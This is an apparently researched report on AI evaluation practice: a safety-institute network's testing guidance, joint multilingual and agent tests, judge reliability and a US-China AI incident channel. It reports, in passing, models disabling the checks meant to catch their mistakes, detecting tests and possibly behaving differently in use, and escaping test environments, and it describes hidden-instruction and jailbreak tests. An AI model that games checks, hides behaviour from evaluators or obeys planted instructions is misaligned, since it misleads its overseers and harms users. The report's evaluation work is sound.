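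The remedy is to split the questions into three separate sets. The evaluator explores with perhaps two to five questions, tunes prompts and settings on 70–80% of the full set, and uses the remaining 20–30% only once, for the score in the report. With 100 questions, that might mean 4 for exploring, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final score.

Splitting the questions avoids a biased score but makes the score noisier. If a model answers about half of the 24 final questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 24), or about 20 percentage points either way, compared with about 10 for all 100 questions. The Network notes that the percentages for the split are only a rule of thumb and that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. That doesn't help much with dangerous capabilities, where experts may have to write every question and a large benchmark is expensive.

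The evaluator next runs the test on a small part of the data to catch mistakes, then runs it in full. The records should include every input and output, the model version, the settings and the company that served the model. The company matters because two providers can run the same model with different memory limits or numerical precision and get noticeably different results. Evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, because safeguards can make a model refuse tasks it is able to do.

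Some errors show up only when someone reads the transcripts. Models have found answers online or disabled the checks that were meant to catch their mistakes. They may also detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model with this awareness and the ability to deceive could appear harmless in testing and then behave differently in use. The Network asks evaluators to report any sign of this awareness in what a model writes, but admits that a model may be aware of the test without writing about it. Measuring unstated awareness is an open research problem.

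### An example with two institutes

These choices can greatly change a model's score. In an invented example, institutes A and B give the same model the same 100 chemistry problems. Institute A allows one attempt per problem and no tools, accepts only the exact answer, and reports a score of 40%. Institute B provides a calculator, allows five attempts per problem, and counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. It also accepts a sound method with a wrong final number, and reports 85%.

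The number of attempts alone could explain the gap. If the model had a 40% chance of success on every attempt at every problem, it would solve 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, of the problems within five attempts. If it always solved the same 40 problems and never solved the other 60, the extra attempts would not raise its score. Real models fall somewhere in between, so the institutes cannot convert one score into the other with a formula and need the records instead.

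Under the Network's guidance, the institutes would first have to agree on what they want to know. Suppose they choose how well the model does on its first attempt with a calculator. Whatever they choose, they also have to mark answers the same way, and they agree to accept only exact answers. Institute B has kept all its records, so it can re-mark its first attempts without running the model again. Institute A has to repeat its test because its records can't show how the model would have done with a calculator.

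| Step (all scores invented) | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 40% | 85% |
| B counts only first attempts | 40% | 72% |
| B accepts only exact answers | 40% | 55% |
| A repeats the test with a calculator | 52% | 55% |

The last gap is three problems out of 100. It could easily be due to chance, since a model's answer to the same problem can vary between runs, even at settings meant to remove randomness.

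Allowing five attempts was a valid choice by B, and may be the better one for assessing misuse, provided the person misusing the model can tell which attempt worked. The guidance requires consistent marking but lets evaluators vary prompts, tools and attempts to suit their purpose. Institutes with different purposes can therefore both follow it and still publish very different scores, but readers can find out why the scores differ.

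### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance covers only automated tests that use existing questions, and mainly tests of capability. The Network chose these because new third-party evaluators will probably start with them. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists what the guidance leaves out, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents that use tools over many steps, and studies of how a model tends to behave. The guidance also leaves out uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person compared with, say, an internet search.

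Many of the limits in company safety policies depend on tests of agents and uplift studies. An evaluator has to test a model as an agent to learn whether it can break into a defended network on its own, and needs an uplift study to learn whether it helps a novice make a pathogen. Many of the Network's practices, including keeping full records, carry over to tests of agents, but agents also raise problems of their own, such as which tools to provide and how to keep the agent from affecting other systems.

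Some of these gaps may close soon. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a request for comments on a draft about uplift. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next guidance. The guidance on agents is more urgent because developers now sell their most capable models largely as agents.

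### The open questions and the members' answers

The members left five questions open in San Diego: whether a test should start from a theory of how a capability leads to harm, what evaluators with little money should do first, what they should publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than a model. Several members published answers in 2026.

Singapore addressed how to test AI systems, meaning the products built around models, including their data sources, filters, memory and tools. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) uses a customer-service chatbot as its example. A model on its own might invent a historical fact, whereas the chatbot might invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous version might pay the wrong refund. Testers should use the chatbot as customers do, with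 the same filters and tools, but in an isolated copy so that no real money moves. They should check both the outcome and the steps that led to it, including whether the chatbot did what it reported doing.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute also suggests how to set a pass mark when no general standard exists. Evaluators can name failures that are unacceptable however good the average result is, and compare the remaining results with those of an earlier version or with human performance. This advice is useful for a company that wants to deploy a chatbot, but less so for extreme risks, where there may be no acceptable earlier version to compare with. The institute acknowledges that realistic tests are also hard to compare with one another, because each reflects a particular product.

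*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, recommends that evaluators publish as much as possible. At a minimum, they should disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflict of interest. They should hold back questions about weapons, details of successful attacks on safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data. How much they share should depend on the audience. The public might learn only how an evaluator built a dataset, a trusted government could see more, and the developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

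ISED gives an example of why reports should include uncertainty. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may not be better. If both models answered the same questions, checking which questions they differ on is a better way to compare them than comparing the two intervals. In a separate document, AI 800-3, NIST applied more elaborate statistical methods to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that these methods often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

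Secret test questions conflict with the Network's call for tests that others can repeat. Canada's compromise is to publish part of a dataset and keep the rest with an impartial body, but it concedes that this would substantially reduce contamination only if a large proportion were withheld. The United States is already trying something similar. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST will test models on data they were not trained on, beginning with models that handle both images and text. Outsiders would have to trust NIST questions they cannot read, so the arrangement depends heavily on the data holder's reputation.

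France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, gave advice on evaluating models with limited resources. According to AISI's summary, evaluators should first ask who will use the result, for which decision, and what result would change that decision. They should start with tests that need few resources and test more thoroughly only if these reveal something. This seems sensible for most purposes, but the initial tests can miss a capability that appears only after careful elicitation, so a negative result should count for less than a positive one.

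In Europe, the AI Act also makes how much testing is enough a legal question. The EU's AI Office and the Commission's research centre co-wrote a paper in *Science* on how to get meaningful information about risks without an excessive burden, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). The Network's guidance cites the paper but still treats what poorly funded evaluators should do first as an open question.

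The AI Office's safety unit also wrote a post for the series on the risks that a test addresses. Canada wants templates to stay flexible, since a rigid form could encourage companies to optimise for it.

### Why access is not the same as evidence

Evaluators need access to a model, however good their methods are. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. They also noted that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

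By September 2026, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) objects that access alone does not make the results useful. In the example above, both institutes had access to the model, but their first reports would still have misled a reader who saw only the scores. Evelyn Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation would create meaningful oversight.

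The difficulty is greatest for the risk that people might lose control of AI systems. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people talk about outsiders "verifying" safety before the science can support it. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

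Apollo Research argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. But more access helps only if evaluators know what to look for and can explain what they find. The Network's guidance gives them a good start on testing capabilities, where a question usually has a right answer, but much less help with alignment, because it does not cover studies of how models tend to behave. The companies that signed the White House Accord promised controls that monitor both capabilities and alignment, so their auditors will have to check the alignment controls with methods that no government has yet agreed on.

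## What the joint tests of AI models found

The Network's members tested models together three times before they agreed on this guidance, and they ran into many of the problems it warns about. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones they tested between November 2024 and July 2025, so the scores are of little use for judging AI today. The lessons about method, which were the main purpose of the exercises, are still more useful.

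| Test | Led by | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks |
| February 2025, safeguards | Singapore and Japan | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages |
| February 2025, cybersecurity | United Kingdom | Mistral Large | 40 hacking tasks and 13,000 prompts, ten runs each |
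| July 2025, leaks and fraud | Singapore | Two unnamed models as agents | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | United Kingdom | Two unnamed open models as agents | 119 hacking tasks, usually ten attempts each |
| 2026, data leaks | Singapore and South Korea | Three agents | 12 routine office and web tasks |

In the first exercise, a trial run, three institutes gave the same model the same tests and got different scores. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the institutes' results on a set of school maths problems differed by more than five percentage points, although all three had first shown the model eight worked examples. The institutes compared code and logs, and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the software that extracted the final number from the model's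 text. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%. On a reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote their prompts differently, and scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%. The American team, which had put the most work into its prompts, got the highest score.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards still work when a harmful request is not in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the members translated 699 English prompts from three public collections into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Swahili, though a few languages got only part of the set. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.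 Singapore tested two models that anyone can download with these prompts. Another model marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and people who knew the language then marked it again. Where the two marks differed, the human one counted.

On average, the reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, even in widely used ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, but scores in all languages were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English. The models did worst on jailbreaking, where in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one of them gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. On privacy, however, the models' English scores were about 8 and 14 points below those in the best other language.

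The jailbreaking scores may understate how well the models would resist jailbreaking in a real product. A product normally keeps the developer's instructions separate from the user's message, but the testers combined the two, which made it harder for the model to tell which to obey. The comparison between languages is less affected because the testers did this in every language. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, has since cited the results in an issue brief that discusses multilingual attacks.

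The United Kingdom led a separate part on cybersecurity. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes 800 runs of hacking tasks in English and Korean, and 130,000 runs on a French benchmark. The summary gives no scores for these runs. The members reported that agreeing on prompts and software beforehand made the results much quicker to review than in the first exercise.

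### Agents that handle money and private data

By the third exercise, the members had moved on to testing agents. The Network published the results on 17 July 2025 at its meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in detail. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The agents used only simulated tools, so sending money to a thief, for example, caused no real harm.

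Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to someone else. The agent passed if the hidden instruction had no effect, but failed if it refused the whole job. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contained a password.

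The better agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher 85.1% and 73.7% in the second exercise, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to work the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not work the tools. Seah and colleagues think the drop may still indicate greater safety problems with agents. That is plausible, because an agent can carry out a harmful request instead of just describing how to do it, but the two exercises differed in too many ways to establish it.

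The averages also combine very different results. In Hindi, the weaker agent passed 31% of the malicious tasks, 32% of the harmless ones and only 11% of those with hidden instructions. A company that saw only the overall rate of 26% would not know that the agent is especially bad at dealing with hidden instructions. The French team concluded that evaluators should report each kind of task separately.

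Small differences between languages in this exercise could be due to chance. For example, the better agent passed 57.1% of the tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. With 156 tasks in each language, the 95% margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(0.571 × 0.429 / 156 + 0.474 × 0.526 / 156), or about 11 points, which is larger than the 9.7-point gap. This formula treats the two sets of results as independent. Comparing the languages task by task could give a more precise estimate, but the agents ran each task only once in each language.

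### Where automated judges and people disagreed

Evaluators use language models as judges because having people read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, it disagreed on 5% or less.

The judge most often went wrong when an answer began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, the user gave a man's name and address and asked whether a lock of his hair would work for a DNA test. The model advised the user to consult a lawyer, but also explained that the hair needed its root. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human reviewer thought it helped the user test someone's DNA without permission.

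These errors are a serious problem because they are as large as the gap between languages that the members were trying to measure. The other languages were at most about 15 points behind English, and the automated judge's marks differed from human marks on 15% of the Telugu answers. Automated marks alone could therefore have hidden a real gap between Telugu and English, or shown one that did not exist.

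Judging agents' behaviour was harder still. The members used two AI judges in the third exercise. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judges disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average, and 36% and 41% of the time in the worst languages. One task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified it as harmless. In another case, a judge identified that the agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal.

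The judges were usually too lenient, so a test that relied on them would make agents look safer than they are. An evaluator can't fix this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because in Mandarin both judges were stricter than people. The developer of one judge says it supports only English, which may explain some of that judge's mistakes, but the other judge also did badly in several languages.

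Some of the disagreement came from the human reviewers, who could not always agree on whether a task was harmful, for example when an agent sent personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In the second exercise, some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. But their inconsistency does not explain most of the differences between languages. Vij and colleagues found that when an answer in English and its counterpart in another language got different marks, the answers themselves differed in over 80% of cases.

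France's institute tried to make the judge's job easier. The original instructions told the judge to identify the type of task before marking the agent's behaviour, although the testers already knew the type. The French version left this step out. The change seems sensible because judges often failed by misreading the task, but France tested it only as a proof of concept.

### How translation changed the tests

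A correct translation can still change what a question tests. The second exercise included a prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, meant to test whether a model would help someone violate copyright. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so an answer that helped the user was no longer a failure. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, although adapted prompts are harder to compare across languages.

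Agents add another difficulty because their tools are computer code. The members translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, and had to decide which parts of the code to leave in English. They mostly followed programmers' usual practice in each language. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail, which would lower the agent's score for a reason unrelated to safety.

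A weak grasp of a language can also make an agent look safer. On the tasks about sensitive information, the weaker agent scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team read the records and found that both agents often failed to run the translated tools, so they could not complete the harmful actions they had started. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. If so, an evaluator who retests only the tasks an earlier model failed could miss the new danger.

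### What different settings did to agents' scores

In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, the British, Australian and EU institutes changed one setting at a time and measured the effect on two agents, identified only as Model E and Model F. In each task, an agent had to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a practice system. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on the easier benchmark, Intercode, and 11% on the harder one, Cybench. Model F succeeded in 57% and 8%. The choice of benchmark affected success rates much more than the choice of agent did, and more than any of the settings did.

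Temperature controls how random a model's output is. The institutes tried values from 0.55 to 1.15. As temperature rose, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by about 39% because the added variety mostly led to unproductive searching. Model F changed little, probably because two of its other settings already limited its randomness. South Korea ran a similar test on the better agent from the fraud and leaks part and found no significant effect between 0 and 1. Evaluators therefore need to check the effect of temperature for each model.

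The full report's list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both name Model F as the agent whose accuracy fell, but the charts and statistical analysis clearly point to Model E. Someone seems to have swapped the names. Readers who rely on the summaries would draw the wrong conclusion about both models and would not notice the mistake without the underlying data.

The number of attempts matters because agents are inconsistent. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others, and Model E did the same on 39. A single attempt may therefore greatly understate what an attacker could do by trying repeatedly. The institutes found that the uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. More attempts on the same tasks also don't show how an agent would do on different ones.

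The token limit caps how many tokens (words or parts of words) an agent can read and write during an attempt. Doubling Model E's limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes on Cybench, even though the model had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. The institutes also used the existing records to estimate the effect of lower limits, counting a success only if the agent had used fewer tokens than the lower limit. By this estimate, both agents achieved nearly all their successes before one million tokens. Newer models may make better use of a large budget, so evaluators should measure the limit again with the same method.

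Changes to the prompts and tools had less effect than the institutes expected. Asking the agents to reason step by step did not improve their scores. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python code, the agents often ran Python through the command line instead. On Intercode, this took 13 times as many tokens for Model E and 120 times as many for Model F, so a small drop in score can come with a large increase in token use.

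### Why the transcripts mattered

The transcripts, step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did, showed that Model E tended to fail by repeating itself until it ran out of tokens, while Model F often gave up.

| Behaviour or problem | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Made the same tool call at least three times in a row | 28.9% of attempts | 12.4% of attempts |
| Repeated nearly the same reasoning | 55.3% of attempts | 3.6% of attempts |
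| Gave up | Under 10% of failures | About 40% of failures |
| Called a tool that did not exist | 2% of attempts | 33% of attempts |
| Met a fault in the test environment | 13% of failures | 40% of failures |

Testers' mistakes caused some of the failures. One Intercode task required a file from the internet, which a person could open in a browser but the agents' virtual machine could not reach. Both agents failed this task on all ten attempts. In another task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues advise evaluators to check that every task is possible and to consider leaving out the results of faulty ones.

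The testers counted environment faults by searching the transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable", which shows that a fault occurred but not that it caused the failure. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, which a more capable agent might have found. A language model did some of the other transcript analysis, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes as an automated judge.

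Transcripts also contained signs that agents had recognised they were being tested. In the English tasks on fraud and leaks, the testers found at least two such cases for one agent and five for the other. One agent created a fake identity for a social security application and described the work as an exercise with a fictional character. Unrealistic tools may have contributed. For example, a simulated search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept search terms that work on the real site.

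More realistic tests seem to make it harder for models to tell that they are being tested. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the British institute simulated research work inside an AI company and asked several models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models did barely better than chance. But a model that does poorly at sorting transcripts might still become suspicious while it works on a task. The institute still lists awareness of the test as a reason for caution about its results.

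### Who ran the tests

Countries could take part in a joint test without running a model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) compared the roles of all ten members and found that Singapore and the United Kingdom had led and run tests in every exercise. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own system and provided the marking instructions. There is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise. The records don't show whether the two countries chose these roles, but Canada's case suggests that a lack of money doesn't fully explain them.

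This division of work affects the quality of the tests as well as fairness between members. In the third exercise, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The Network has no Indian member, and its only Swahili-speaking member did not design the judges' instructions. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this caused the errors, but a team that speaks the language is more likely to notice them early.

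The United States helped to lead the first exercise and contributed to the analysis of the second, but it is not among the nine listed participants in the third. Neither Seah and colleagues nor Adan and colleagues give a reason. It was still a member of the Network that December, when, according to NIST, CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego. The third exercise also used CAISI's version of the Cybench benchmark.

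### A smaller joint test in 2026

Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise by the whole Network as of October 2026. But Singapore and South Korea ran their own joint test to see whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work, when nobody is attacking them. They first described it in January in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

In the full report, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) describe 12 tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival and finding information on websites. The tasks covered five risks, including failing to recognise that a password is sensitive and failing to tell colleagues from outsiders. Both institutes used the same scenarios, but each built its own test environment. They also wrote separate marking instructions for each task, as the French team had recommended after the third exercise.

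None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often agents leak data in general, but they show that an agent can finish a job and still mishandle information. Singapore AISI concludes that correct results are not enough to judge an agent's safety. For example, a tester who checked only that a new employee's accounts worked would not notice that the agent had opened files it did not need. The third exercise had counted clumsy and dangerous behaviour together as failures, but in this one the institutes assessed task completion and data handling separately.

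## How the United States and China would warn each other of AI incidents

China takes no part in the Network's joint tests, so the two countries with the most advanced AI industries have no shared way to examine each other's models before an incident. In 2026 they discussed warning each other after one occurs. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The Washington meeting led to an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither government has explained how it would work.

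### From Beijing to Washington

At the Beijing meeting, the leaders discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The White House said they had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Chinese officials have since used to frame most of their dealings with Washington.

The proposal for a warning system became public on 20 September, four days before the leaders' talks at the White House. After a weekend in New York with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). Bessent wanted more transparency between "the No.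 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). It was at most the first under Trump, because American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That meeting produced nothing lasting, which is a reason not to expect too much from the new talks.

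On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House announced the channel a few hours later.

### Two announcements of one channel

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday, 25 September, Washington time. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the agreement the next day. The table compares the wording of the fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with that of Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

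| Point | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two accounts agree on nearly everything except what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but Xinhua continued to use "AI". The difference probably does not affect the channel's scope, because American officials mostly use the new term for AI of any kind.

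More importantly, Bessent had described the American proposal as covering incidents that could affect national security, and neither announcement includes this condition. Either the governments decided to cover more kinds of incident, or they left the scope for later. The second seems more likely, because a channel for every AI incident would have to carry reports of chatbots giving bad medical advice.

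Chinese officials also described a wider purpose. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi called on the two countries to continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said that the leaders had agreed to do so, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The American statements on the dialogue and the channel promise an exchange of views and a means of contact, but not joint prevention. A Chinese official could therefore expect help in stopping a criminal who uses an American model, while an American official might think a message about the criminal is enough.

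ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the governments agreed at the same summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. They have not said which line an officer should use if a military AI system goes wrong.

### The path of a warning

The governments still have much to settle, as a hypothetical case shows. An AI agent that an American company is testing gets out of its test environment, as Anthropic's models did, and into the computers that control the cranes at a Chinese port. The port's security staff see commands arriving from an American data centre and can't tell whether they come from a runaway agent, a criminal or the American military.

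| Step | Status | What the governments have said |
|---|---|---|
| An event triggers a message | Agreed in outline | The channel is for AI incidents. The United States proposed those that could affect national security |
| An office sends it | Unknown | Nothing about who operates the channel |
| The message describes the event | Unknown | Nothing about its contents |
| The receiver checks it | Unknown | Nothing about evidence or inspection |
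| The governments respond | Unknown | A separate dialogue covers risks and benefits in general |

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to require a warning. If only actual damage counted, the warning about the port would arrive after a crane had dropped a container. If any unauthorised entry counted, there might be so many warnings that nobody would read them carefully. A sensible compromise might be to report any unauthorised entry into systems that control physical equipment, whether or not it does damage.

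Officials in Washington must know about an event before they can send a message about it. The company will probably find out first, from its own logs, but the White House Accord does not require companies to tell the government. The American government could therefore learn about the agent from an angry Chinese official, which the channel should prevent.

It is also unclear who would write the message. Bessent and He negotiated the idea alongside tariffs, but a finance ministry would not normally investigate a break-in at a port. Whichever office writes it needs technical staff on duty at night and permission to admit a private company's mistake before the company's lawyers approve the wording.

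A useful first message could briefly cover when the activity began, which networks the agent reached, whether it is still running, what the company is doing to stop it, and what nobody knows yet. Each side will want more information than it is willing to share. The sender, for example, would have good reason to leave out how the agent got in, because American ports may have the same weakness.

The Chinese receiver can use the port's logs to check whether the commands came at the stated times and stopped when the Americans said they had shut the agent down. Proving that the entry was an accident might also require the company's records of the test, which contain information about an unreleased model that the company would be reluctant to give a foreign government.

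Even if the receiver believes a warning, the two sides still have to work out what happens next. The port may want compensation, or the names of other victims. The Chinese government may want assurance that the same agent won't return, or may decide to disconnect the port from foreign networks. At a minimum, the receiver should confirm that the message has arrived, because otherwise the sender has to guess whether anyone has read it.

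### What happened on the Moscow hotline

Berkowitz reported that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The real hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter link, and each side typed in its own language. The two governments agreed on it in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive, and it opened that August.

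The best example of the hotline's use is from the Six-Day War of June 1967, when the American and Soviet governments exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. The Soviet navy might well have seen the aircraft, but it could not have worked out their purpose by watching them.

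The hotline was less useful in December 1979, when President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The equipment worked, but it could not guarantee a truthful reply. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, answered that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, and Carter publicly called this false.

The 1963 memorandum between the United States and the Soviet Union provided for the link's use "in time of emergency" but did not define a crisis. An annex gave the details of the circuits and machines. The two governments had used the line for eight years before they promised, in 1971, to notify each other at once of an accidental or unexplained event that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. This is encouraging for the AI channel, which also lacks a definition of a crisis, although a possible nuclear explosion is far easier to recognise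 than an AI incident. But the Americans and Soviets settled the technical arrangements at the start, while the United States and China have announced neither technical arrangements nor a definition.

### What a warning is worth

Even a limited channel could help, because the receiver of a warning need not fully believe it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that an intrusion at a port is a deliberate American attack rather than an accident. They expect the American government to send a warning after 90% of real accidents, and to send a false one as a cover story after 30% of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance that the intrusion is deliberate falls to (0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9), or 12.5%. That may be low enough for them to wait a day before retaliating.

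The next table repeats the calculation for less reliable warnings. All the numbers are invented.

| Share of accidents that lead to a warning | Chance of a deliberate attack if a warning arrives | Chance if no warning arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |

The last column shows why a definition matters. If the two governments have agreed that an intrusion of this kind requires a warning, silence is alarming. Without such an agreement, silence might only mean that the Americans did not think the event counted, so the Chinese can infer much less from it. In the bottom row, a warning is equally likely after an accident and after an attack, so the channel is useless.

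A reliable channel could also make a misunderstanding worse. In the top row, silence raises the suspicion of an attack from 30% to 75%, even though the American government may have said nothing only because the company had not told it about the incident. A duty on companies to report incidents to their own government may therefore be as important as any agreement between the two governments.

Supporters of the channel mostly make the simpler argument that people who already talk to each other handle a crisis better. Kelly and colleagues call for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit's working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating, although the summit had brought no major breakthrough. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that the mechanism sets a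 precedent other countries may follow. Routine use would also let each side learn how far to trust a warning about a major incident, by checking the other's warnings about minor ones against its own logs.

The history of American and Chinese crisis lines gives sceptics some reason to doubt that an AI incident channel would work. The two defence ministries already had a telephone link in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China refused, saying that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere. China treated the call as something to grant when relations were good. If it treated an incident channel the same way, the channel could fail when relations were bad and it was still needed.

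There is not much trust in the AI talks either. In the November interview where he praised cooperation with China, Bessent also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official who believes this would probably doubt a Chinese message that describes an intrusion as an accident, and Chinese officials would probably doubt a similar message from the United States.

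A limited channel still seems better than none, because it requires few resources and the receiver can ignore a warning that looks false. But most of the benefit depends on details that the governments have not yet announced. A short list of events that always require a warning, and one named office in each capital, would probably be more useful than another general statement by the leaders.

### What each government confirmed in Shenzhen

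Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. American officials speaking on television reported two apparent advances on AI from the meeting: a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, and an agreement on "minimum guardrails".

| Claim | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Humans must take part in major military decisions | Bessent, in an interview with CNBC | Not mentioned |
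| The two countries want "minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview with NBC | Not mentioned |
| AI must stay under human control | Bessent, for military uses | Xi, for AI in general |
| The two countries should coordinate on AI safety | Not in Bessent's reported remarks | Xi |

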